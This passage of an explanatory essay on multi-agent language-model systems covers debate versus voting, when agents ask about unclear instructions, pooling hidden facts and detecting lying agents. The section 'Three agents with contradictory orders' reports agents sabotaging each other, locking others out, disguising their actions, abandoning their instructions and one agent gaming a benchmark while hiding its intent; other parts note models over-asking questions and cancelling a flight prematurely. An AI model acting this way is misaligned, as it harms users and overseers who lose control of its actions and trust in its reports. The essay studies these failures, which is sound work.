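On these averages, voting did better than every form of debate tested. The worst form had a central agent combine the others' answers. Debate did better than voting on some sets of questions. For example, in a test on medical questions with agents playing roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%.

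Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate might not help. Suppose an agent has A units of belief, of which pA support the correct answer, so it gives that answer with probability p. It then reads n answers, each correct with probability p, and adds one unit of belief for each. On average, np of the new units support the correct answer, so the agent's new probability of being right is, on average,

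(pA + np)/(A + n) = p.

An agent with 10 units, six of which support the correct answer, is right 60% of the time. If it reads five answers, of which three are correct on average, it will have an average of nine correct units out of 15, which is still 60%. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its present one, a martingale. Voting can raise accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right about 68% of the time. A vote after a debate loses some of this benefit because the agents have influenced each other.

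The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging whether they are correct. An agent that can follow an argument may recognize a good answer even if only one other agent gives it. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at questions where at least one agent starts with the right answer but the majority is wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, 15 are of this kind, 70 are ones the majority gets right, and 15 are ones no agent gets right. If debate corrects the answer to six of the first group, makes three of the 70 wrong, and solves one that no agent had solved, it gets four more questions right than voting does.

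Zhao and colleagues found that, with the model Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate scored an average of 74.8% on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Most of the gap came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and voting scored 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

In a larger comparison, *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found no overall advantage for debate. They tested 23 small models and gave debate and voting the same number of answers. Debate averaged 84.4% accuracy and voting 84.8%, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Giving the agents unusual personalities lowered accuracy, most of all when the personalities were very similar.

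The same study gives some indirect support to non-compromise. Teams that mixed different models corrected a wrong initial majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. The support is indirect because these agents all took part from the start, whereas Minsky's third agent joins only when two others disagree. The mixed teams scored about one percentage point lower than a vote among the same models. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing models was critical to the success of ReConcile, another discussion system inspired by Minsky. Mixing models may therefore improve a debate without making it better than a vote.

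For questions with one right answer, a builder should start by having agents answer independently and then vote. Debate is worth adding when agents can check each other's reasoning. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that the best way to end a debate also depends on the task. Voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while requiring agreement improved them by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

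### Conversation inside one model

A single model's reasoning can also look like a discussion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with two that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave the models 8,262 problems and used another language model to find signs of conversation in the responses, such as an objection to an earlier step or a question followed by an answer. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than that of its ordinary counterpart to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

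They also tested whether this style affects accuracy. In a smaller model, they found an internal feature that is active on words such as "Oh!" when one speaker reacts to another. Strengthening it raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a small model for correct answers in the right format. Self-questioning became more common in its output, though they did not reward it. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than those first trained on monologues, scoring about 38% after 40 steps compared with about 28%.

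Kim, Lai and colleagues suggest that reasoning models simulate a society whose members have different personalities and expertise. Their measurements don't establish this. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results more often, which could improve accuracy without any society. Another model judged the number of "voices". On transcripts of human debates, that model attributed 82% of the words correctly with two speakers and 69% with four. A single model's reasoning has no real speakers against which to check such attributions.

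The voices belong to one model and appear in one text, so each can draw on everything the others have written. Even if they are a useful description, they don't have the communication problem that Minsky was trying to solve. The dialogue experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that training small models on conversations helps them learn to reason.

### Which borrowings have experimental support

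| Borrowing | How close it is to Minsky's idea | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace (paranomes) | Partial, because agents must read and interpret the entries | Large gains when agents hold different data, small ones on exam questions |
| Saved skills and contexts (K-lines) | Loose for skills, closer for contexts | An analogy; a skill can help without working like a K-line |
| Restating a task (re-duplication) | Close, with an added check by the sender | An analogy; the picture-question society used summaries, but its score is for the whole system |
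| Supervising agent (B-brain) | Close if it watches for faults in the process | An analogy, though the faults it would catch are common |
| Third view (non-compromise) | Close if the third agent brings a new perspective | Indirect, from mixed teams that corrected more wrong majorities |
| Debate (society of mind) | Loose, because the agents are general and often identical | Better than one agent, but often no better than a vote |
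| Conversation within one model (society of mind) | Loose, because the voices share one model and one text | Good for the conversational style, weak for an internal society |

Shared workspaces have the strongest support, but even those results don't test Minsky's claim that agents must tolerate ambiguity. Most of the debate experiments used questions with clear wording and a known answer. Testing his claim would require giving agents instructions with several reasonable readings and measuring how often the agents did what the sender wanted.

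## Deciding when to ask about an unclear message or instruction

An agent that receives an unclear message can ask the sender what it means, act on the most likely reading, or refuse to act. Language models often guess, as a lenient receiver does when a message leaves out the time zone. A builder could try to prevent unclear messages by making every message completely precise, but much of the added detail would repeat what the receiver already knows.

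### Why efficient messages are ambiguous

The linguist Noam Chomsky has cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that any efficient means of communication will be ambiguous. Their argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If M is the intended meaning and C is the context, then

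H(M) > H(M | C)

whenever the context is informative. H(M) is the listener's uncertainty without the context, and H(M | C) is the average uncertainty that remains with it. An efficient message supplies only what remains, so it looks ambiguous to anyone who sees it out of context.

The message "send the large order by Friday" has eight readings, or three bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Suppose the two agents have always used "send" to mean when goods leave the building, and have always kept London time. That context leaves only the choice between two orders, which is one bit. If they have just been discussing one of those orders, so that it is 90% likely to be the right one, less than half a bit remains.

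Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that ambiguity saves effort. If two meanings rarely occur in the same context, a language can use one short word for both, as English uses "run" for a score in baseball and a tear in a pair of tights. Short, common words should therefore have more meanings than long, rare ones, and the data supported this in English, German and Dutch. Words with common sound patterns should likewise have more homophones, which was true in German and Dutch but not in English.

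A longer message is sometimes worth the extra effort. Pilots say "Bravo" instead of "B" because a listener on a noisy radio could easily mistake "B" for another letter. The argument for short messages also depends on the listener being able to use the context easily and having nearly the same expectations as the speaker. Agents that have seen different information may not share those expectations.

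### When sender and receiver expect different things

In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues worked out how much detail a sender needs to add when the sender and receiver have different expectations. Ordinary compression methods can fail badly in this case. For example, a sender could save space by sending the number 3 for the third most likely meaning, but a receiver that ranks the meanings slightly differently could decode it as a different one.

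In their model, the sender gives each meaning m a probability p(m) and the receiver gives it a probability q(m). The sender doesn't know q, but does know that the two differ by at most a factor of α:

p(m)/α ≤ q(m) ≤ αp(m).

The sender and receiver both have a dictionary that lists the possible meanings of every message. The receiver picks the listed meaning it considers most likely. The sender uses the shortest message for which it considers the intended meaning more than α² times as likely as any other listed meaning. The factor is squared because the receiver might consider the right meaning α times less likely than the sender does, and a wrong one α times more likely.

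Suppose the purchasing agent estimates that 40% of its requests concern order A and 10% concern order B, and that "the large order" could mean either. If α is 2, the warehouse agent might estimate 20% for both, so it could misread the phrase and the purchasing agent should give the order number. If α is 1.5, the warehouse agent's estimates must be at least 27% for A and at most 15% for B, so it will take the phrase to mean order A.

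This safety margin makes messages only slightly longer. Juba and colleagues prove that the average message needs at most H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, where H(p) is the sender's uncertainty about what it will have to say, so doubling α adds two bits to this limit. A builder's harder problem is that nobody knows α. It is probably small for two copies of a model with the same records and much larger for agents from different companies.

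Juba and colleagues suggest a way around this for computers and printers. The computer assumes a small α, checks whether the document arrived correctly, and tries again with a larger α if it did not. Similarly, agents could send a short message first and add detail only if the receiver restates it incorrectly. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) also considers receivers that may fail with some small probability. How much failure is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be.

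### A rule for asking

The receiver in these models can't ask questions, but most agents can. Suppose the likeliest reading is right with probability p, an error costs L, and a question that settles the matter costs c. Acting on the likeliest reading costs (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose the warehouse agent is 80% sure which order is "the large order", and asking takes three minutes. If sending the wrong order would take 50 minutes to fix, guessing loses ten minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If both orders are still in the building and swapping them takes five minutes, guessing loses one minute on average, so the agent should act. The two choices are equally good when a mistake takes 15 minutes to fix.

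Under the same rule, an agent facing a possible 50-minute error should ask unless it is at least 94% sure, while one facing a five-minute error should ask only if it is less than 40% sure. An agent that uses the same confidence threshold for every task will therefore ask too often about trivial matters and too rarely about serious ones.

Some questions don't get a useful answer. If s is the probability that the answer settles the matter, and the agent otherwise uses its best guess, it should ask when s(1 − p)L > c. In the 50-minute case, asking is worthwhile if s is above 30%.

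The agent can also act and state its assumption, for example by writing "I'm packing PO-4471, and the carrier collects it at four." A mistake wastes five minutes instead of 50 if the purchasing agent corrects it before four. The average loss is then one minute plus the time it takes to write and read the note, which can be less than the time lost by asking. This works only if the purchasing agent reads the note in time, and it is unsuitable for irreversible actions.

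#### Misreadings in a chain of agents

Small risks of misunderstanding add up when work passes through many agents. If six handoffs each have a 95% chance of being understood, and misreadings are independent, the chance that all six are understood is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To raise this to 95%, each handoff would have to be understood more than 99% of the time. If misreadings tend to occur together, perhaps because some jobs are unclear from beginning to end, more than 74% of jobs will be completed without a misreading.

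An early mistake usually wastes more work than a late one because other agents build on it. Suppose each of the six receiving agents works for ten minutes and nobody notices a mistake until the end. A misreading at the first handoff wastes 60 minutes of work, and one at the last handoff wastes ten. With a 5% risk each time, the expected loss falls from three minutes at the first handoff to half a minute at the last. If a question takes one minute, the first four agents should ask, the fifth can do either, and the sixth should go ahead without asking. A check halfway through would reduce the work lost to early mistakes and so the need for questions.

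### How often models ask

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models would ask about unclear requests. It started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", and used language models to simulate six kinds of user. Some users answered questions precisely, others gave vague, contradictory, wrong or off-topic answers, and some refused to explain. At each turn, the model being tested had to decide whether to ask or answer.

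Every opening request needed a clarifying question, but the models asked one only 77% of the time on average. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon and that this gets worse as conversations get longer. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 fell from 87% on the first turn to 51% on the second and 21% on the third.

These figures are weaker evidence of a growing bias than they appear to be. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within one percentage point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's average score across the six kinds of user. We would expect this if a conversation counted as correct only when every decision so far had been right. Scores would then fall from turn to turn even if the models remained just as willing to ask.

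Some models also asked too many questions. After a user had given a precise answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped asking only 37% of the time. When the user refused to explain, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped only 15% of the time. An agent like this could delay a whole team by repeatedly asking a partner that has nothing to add.

#### What people ask about

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 recorded conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. The builders often asked about missing details of the task, such as a block's colour or which way a row should point. But they almost never asked about ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the red end". Instead, they placed a block and asked "like that?"

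When language models took the builder's place, they asked fewer questions about the task than people did, but more about references. For 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object or place, the people asked no relevant questions at the time, while Llama 3.3 asked five. The sample is small, and the models, unlike the people, had instructions to include a question if anything might be unclear.

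The rule for asking explains much of the people's behaviour. A misplaced block takes seconds to move, so building first is often quicker than asking. But one builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", guessed and then had to rebuild a large part of the structure. A language model shown the same instruction asked whether it should mirror the blocks.

#### Whether models ask more when mistakes are serious

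A model that followed the rule would be more careful when it was about to change something. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was clear, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or a contradiction. A model passed only if it carried out the first and refused or asked about the second. A model acting at random would pass at most a quarter of the pairs.

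Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of the tasks. The models correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only required information. They therefore showed no sign of considering how serious a mistake would be. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

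Newer models aren't reliably better at holding back when they should. Later Claude and Gemini models improved, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at this, even though they completed more of the clear tasks. Until a model has shown that it can judge these cases, an ordinary program should require confirmation before any action that would be hard to reverse.

### Prompting and training agents to ask

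The simplest remedy is to have the agent estimate how unclear the request is. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates this estimate from the agent's confidence in its next action. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because many shirts are similar or because the user never gave a size, and only the second problem calls for a question. Matsnev's prompt tells the agent to rate the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing) and to ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

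Matsnev tried this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked details. Agents distinguished clear from unclear tasks better this way than when they gave a single confidence score, but the results varied greatly. When GPT-5.1 asked about a household task, it was right to ask 94% of the time, but it asked about only 48% of the unclear household tasks and 11% of the unclear shopping tasks.

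The extra instructions also slightly lowered average success across all the tests, including ones with no deliberately unclear tasks, from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0%. Matsnev found that some agents used so much of their reasoning to judge whether the request was clear that they gave little thought to the action.

A threshold of 0.5 treats all mistakes as equally serious. Under the rule, an agent should ask once the chance of a misreading exceeds c/L, which is 6% for the 50-minute error and 60% for the five-minute one. But the agent needs a realistic estimate of that chance, and GPT-5.1 was consistently overconfident about its actions. If the warehouse agent is 95% sure but right only 80% of the time, it will estimate the expected loss from the 50-minute error at 2.5 minutes and go ahead without asking, although the true figure is ten minutes. A builder can correct for this by recording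 how often the agent is right at each level of confidence.

#### Rewarding useful questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains models to choose when to ask and what to ask. In one example, a user asks for a figure from a financial table without saying whether they want 2018 or 2019. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering it straight away. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets no bonus or penalty for answering one.

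A second reward measures how useful each question is. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is proportional to

log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it).

If the reply raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4. If the question is vague and brings no new information, the difference is close to zero.

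The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on questions about financial tables. The last column shows how closely the final answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Let the model decide | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
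| Train on examples only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Train with both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

Without training, the model asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. The rewards reversed this. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. About 60% of its questions would still be unnecessary. This may be acceptable if an agent can answer each question in a few seconds, but it is hard to justify if a person has to answer.

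In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) left the working agent unchanged and trained a small second model to ask questions for it. After each action, the second model decides whether something is missing. Its reward depends on how much the user's answer raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. Across five working agents, average success on shop and airline tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

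When Deng and colleagues forced the second model to ask questions more often, success rose at first but then levelled off or fell, probably because irrelevant answers filled up the agent's record of the task. Rewarding questions that another model judged to be well written didn't solve the problem. With one working agent, it lowered success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%.

Asking better questions can fix only the failures that unclear instructions cause. The same agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and 18% when it had the user's full intentions from the start, so most of its failures had other causes. Before adding a system for asking questions, a builder can run this comparison by giving the agents a few perfectly clear instructions and seeing how much better they do.

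### Whether the results apply between agents

These studies test how a model responds to people, simulated users or written tasks. None of them has one working agent ask another what it meant.

| Study | Who gave the instruction | What happened after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Simulated users | The user gave one of six kinds of reply |
| Madge and colleagues | People in recorded conversations | Nobody answered the models |
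| Liu and colleagues | Written tasks | The task ended |
| Matsnev | Written tasks | The agent received the full instruction |
| Li and colleagues | A simulated user | The user answered, knowing the intended request |
| Deng and colleagues | A simulated user | The user answered if the question was specific |

The findings about noticing ambiguity probably carry over to messages between agents, because a model interprets much the same words whoever wrote them. The benefit of asking is less certain. The simulated users in the training studies knew what they wanted, but a purchasing agent may be passing on a person's request without knowing which order that person meant, and it might invent an answer when asked. The sender may also never have decided, as Minsky's view of ambiguity suggests. In either case, the warehouse agent's question should go to the person or agent that can decide, and the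 purchasing agent needs a way to reply "I don't know".

Asking another agent usually takes less time than asking a user, since an agent can often answer in seconds. This is a reason for agents to ask each other more often than the studies of users suggest. But each exchange uses tokens and adds to both agents' records, and two agents that keep asking each other questions may never start work.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

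Agents also have to interpret what other agents do. In an experiment from August 2026, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in TypeScript and one in Go. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

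Each order was clear by itself but did not cover what to do if another agent had been told something different. When the agents found that something kept replacing their work, they quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others, shutting down one another's programs, blocking one another's access and disguising what they were doing. Every model Anthropic tested behaved this way.

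In some runs, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or they were still fighting when the four hours ended. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

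The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents realized that the others were following different orders. They left notes in the shared files to explain the conflict and apologize, removed their harmful code, and asked for a person to step in. They could have left a note at the start. Suppose an agent was 95% sure that the others were hostile, and a wrong guess would waste the whole four hours. Acting on that guess would waste 12 minutes on average, far longer than it takes to write a short note asking the others what their orders were.

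In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter without involving a person. They agreed to test the speed of each version of the program and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions.

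This ended the conflict, but nobody had told the agents that speed should decide it. A user might have chosen TypeScript because the company's programmers know it, and would have received a faster program that those programmers couldn't maintain. Agents can learn by asking one another that their orders conflict, but not whose order should take priority. The builder should therefore tell each agent who else may be working on the program and who settles conflicts between their orders. The builder should also withhold the permissions that would let one agent lock out another, and have agents with conflicting orders stop changing the program until the person who settles conflicts replies.

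## Pooling what different agents know

An agent can see an unclear message and ask about it, but asking for a fact is much harder when nothing suggests that another agent has it. If the members of a team have read different files, they may together have every fact they need for a good decision but still agree on a bad one without comparing what they know.

### A hiring decision

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour one option, but the facts that only one member knows favour another when combined. Suppose three agents are choosing between two candidates, and every strength or weakness counts equally. The numbers come from an example in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, with the candidates' letters swapped.

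| | Known to all three | Known only to agent 1 | Known only to agent 2 | Known only to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate A** | 3 strengths | 2 weaknesses | 2 weaknesses | 2 weaknesses |
| **Candidate B** | 3 weaknesses | 2 strengths | 2 strengths | 2 strengths |

Each of the three agents sees three strengths and two weaknesses for A, and two strengths and three weaknesses for B, so they all prefer A. With all the facts, B is clearly better, because it has six strengths and three weaknesses while A has three strengths and six weaknesses.

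Discussion may not help, because all three agents already know every fact in A's favour, so an agent that argues for A, its favourite, tells the others nothing new. Each agent starts with A two points ahead, and each new private fact it hears cuts that lead by one point, so it must hear at least three before it prefers B. If the other two agents each mention two of the ten facts they know, chosen at random, it will hear only 1.6 new ones on average. It will also hear A's strengths repeated, which can look like confirmation.

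People often fail to pool what they know, too. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an analysis of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them.

### Two tests on AI agents

In 2026, Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy. After a discussion, each agent voted for one of two options. Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. If all four agents had voted according to one coin toss, they would have been right half the time.

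*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced a larger test called HiddenBench. In one of its tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No single fact seems decisive, so an agent has little reason to think its own is important.

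| | Anthropic | HiddenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Choices between two options | 65 tasks, mostly written by GPT-4.1 |
| Models | Claude models | 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta |
| Measure | Groups in which most votes went to the best option | Agents that chose the best option |
| Groups with divided facts | 85% for Mythos 5, 17–36% for the others | 30.1% on average, 67.1% for the best model |
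| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% | 80.7% on average |

The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when they had all the facts and rarely solved it before discussion when the facts were divided among them. This selection explains the agents' low scores before discussion, but not their low scores afterwards. On three tasks that people also tried, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. It raised the agents' accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, while agents who had all the facts scored 73.3%. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third for the agents.

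Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better. But Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well a group would do, so a builder has to test the group itself.

### Why the facts stay hidden

The agents could use the facts once they had them. When every agent had to disclose all its information in the first round, accuracy on 18 HiddenBench tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything, without requiring it, raised accuracy to only 46.7% in a trial on three tasks. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion helped Gemini much more than GPT-4.1, since a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned.

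Even an agent that doubts the majority may not admit it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe this with three rates. When an agent disagrees with the majority it can see, it states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. The third rate, γ, measures how strongly openly stated disagreement moves agents toward the correct answer. In each round, a small correct minority is multiplied by

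1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, this limit is about 55%. At these values, the minority grows by 27% a round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for both a private and a public answer. Discussion generally helped less when agents withheld more disagreement. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. But models that reasoned at length before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. In the hiring example, such agents would keep praising A. The equation leaves out the evidence that agents exchange, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start when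 agents revealed hidden clues.

Instructing one agent to disagree does not reliably improve a group's accuracy. In groups of four, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on HiddenBench tasks from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### One liar among four scouts

Agents also have to judge whether the facts they receive are true. In a companion test, Anthropic had a listener make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. The listener relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

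Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted that scout. Suppose the southern road allows 50 km/h, and two honest scouts report 60 km/h on the northern road while the liar reports 20 km/h. The reports for the northern road average about 47 km/h, so a listener that trusts everyone takes the slower southern road, while one that ignores the liar takes the northern road.

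Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to a policy that had perfect information about who was lying. However, the liar was fairly easy to catch because it never changed its rate of lying to protect its reputation.

### Trust and suspicion

The informed agent in the hiring example and the lying scout look much alike to a listener, because each reports something that no other agent does. A more suspicious listener is harder to fool but also dismisses more true reports that only one agent can make.

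Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation*, use signal detection theory to separate how readily an agent gives way overall from how well it distinguishes good challenges from bad ones. They measure the second as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct challenges it accepts, F is the share of wrong ones it accepts, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. The table applies the formula to made-up listeners.

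| Listener | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| More suspicious | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| More trusting | 84% | 50% | 1 |
| Better at telling them apart | 84% | 16% | 2 |

An instruction can easily change how suspicious an agent is without making it better at judging what it hears. Basta and colleagues told seven models to change their answers only if they had checked the matter again or received evidence they could check. This mainly changed how readily the models gave way, and only one became better at telling right challenges from wrong ones. The challenges came from users, so the result may not fully apply to challenges from other agents. Training can have the same drawback. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist wrong arguments largely stopped accepting right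 ones, while models trained both to resist wrong arguments and to accept right ones did best overall.

A warning can still help. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some agents a false passage about a question. A one-sentence warning that the text might be unreliable restored up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when agents voted, and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. But an agent could often answer these questions from what it already knew, whereas it would have to be told that candidate B has an excellent reference.

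The listener can often do better by distinguishing contradiction from lack of confirmation. If two scouts saw the same road as a third but reported a different speed, their reports are evidence against the third's, whereas the fact that two agents never read B's reference is no reason to think it false. This distinction is harder to use when several agents repeat the same report, because repetition can look like independent confirmation.

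*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combined the two problems. Five agents each saw part of a sequence of an object's moves and had to work out where it ended up. Two of them saw the last move. When everyone was honest, most of the other agents reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two witnesses lied, this fell to 14.2%, even though the other witness still told the truth.

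In another test with GPT-5.5, the lying witness gave its report and left before the discussion. The remaining agents reached a correct majority 47 percentage points less often than when the witness left without reporting anything. They had enough evidence without the witness's report, but kept repeating the lie. Adding three observers with no evidence cut wrong majorities by 90%, but also reduced correct majorities, because the observers made the group less certain of everything.

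### Remedies

| Remedy | Effect on a lone informed agent | Effect on a liar | Tests on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report private facts before discussion | Puts its facts in front of everyone | Also gives the liar a hearing | Yes, with large gains when agents were honest |
| Record sources | Shows that its report is first-hand | Shows when many reports come from one source | Yes for keeping claims intact, but not for catching lies |
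| Reputation | Helps if its record is good | Limits its influence until it has earned trust | Yes, on mathematics and coding questions |
| Independent votes | Leaves it outvoted | Keeps it from persuading the others | Yes, with gains only when few agents were misled |

**Reporting facts first** has the strongest support. Besides forced disclosure, Li, Naito and Shirado tested a lighter procedure. In two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

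Agents with long documents first have to find the relevant facts. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on legal, financial, medical and software material. Dividing the decisive facts among agents, rather than giving them all to one, lowered success by 22.9 percentage points. Making the agents find those facts in source material lowered it by another 19.9 points. Irrelevant material was especially harmful in a set of tax cases, where the team's success fell from about 70% to 22% when agents that held none of the decisive facts received source documents. Removing those agents' messages brought it back to 69%. A builder should therefore ask for facts that bear on the decision, not for everything in the file. The question shouldn't be too narrow either, because a coordinator that asked about one detail often missed other facts the same agent had.

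**Source records** help a claim keep its meaning as it passes between agents. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent unsupported claims through chains of five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. Without records, 62.7% of claims kept their meaning to the end when all five agents ran on one model, and 31.3% did when they ran on five different models. When each message carried the claim's source, evidence and history, 97% kept their meaning in single-model chains. Part of this gain may come from the fixed fields, which gave agents less reason to rewrite the claim than a free summary did. The records didn't establish whether a claim was true. They would help against a liar by showing that four agents repeating a claim all got it from one witness, which Yan and colleagues recommend checking.

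**Reputation** lets a listener trust some agents more than others. Anthropic points out that people have reputations, courts and peer review to catch misplaced trust, while agents usually have no record of each other's past behaviour. But giving them a record is not enough. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. They then switched the two peers, so that the reliable one gave the wrong answer. One trained model's accuracy on mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, which suggests that it mostly ignored the record. Making models assess the peers' reliability before seeing the new question worked better, raising one untrained model's accuracy on coding problems from 50.0% to 75.7%.

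A dishonest agent can also earn trust before it attacks. If votes are weighted by past reputation, three dishonest agents with high ratings could outvote seven honest ones. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks each new answer and limits the combined influence of copies of one model. Under attack, this method scored 62.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative.

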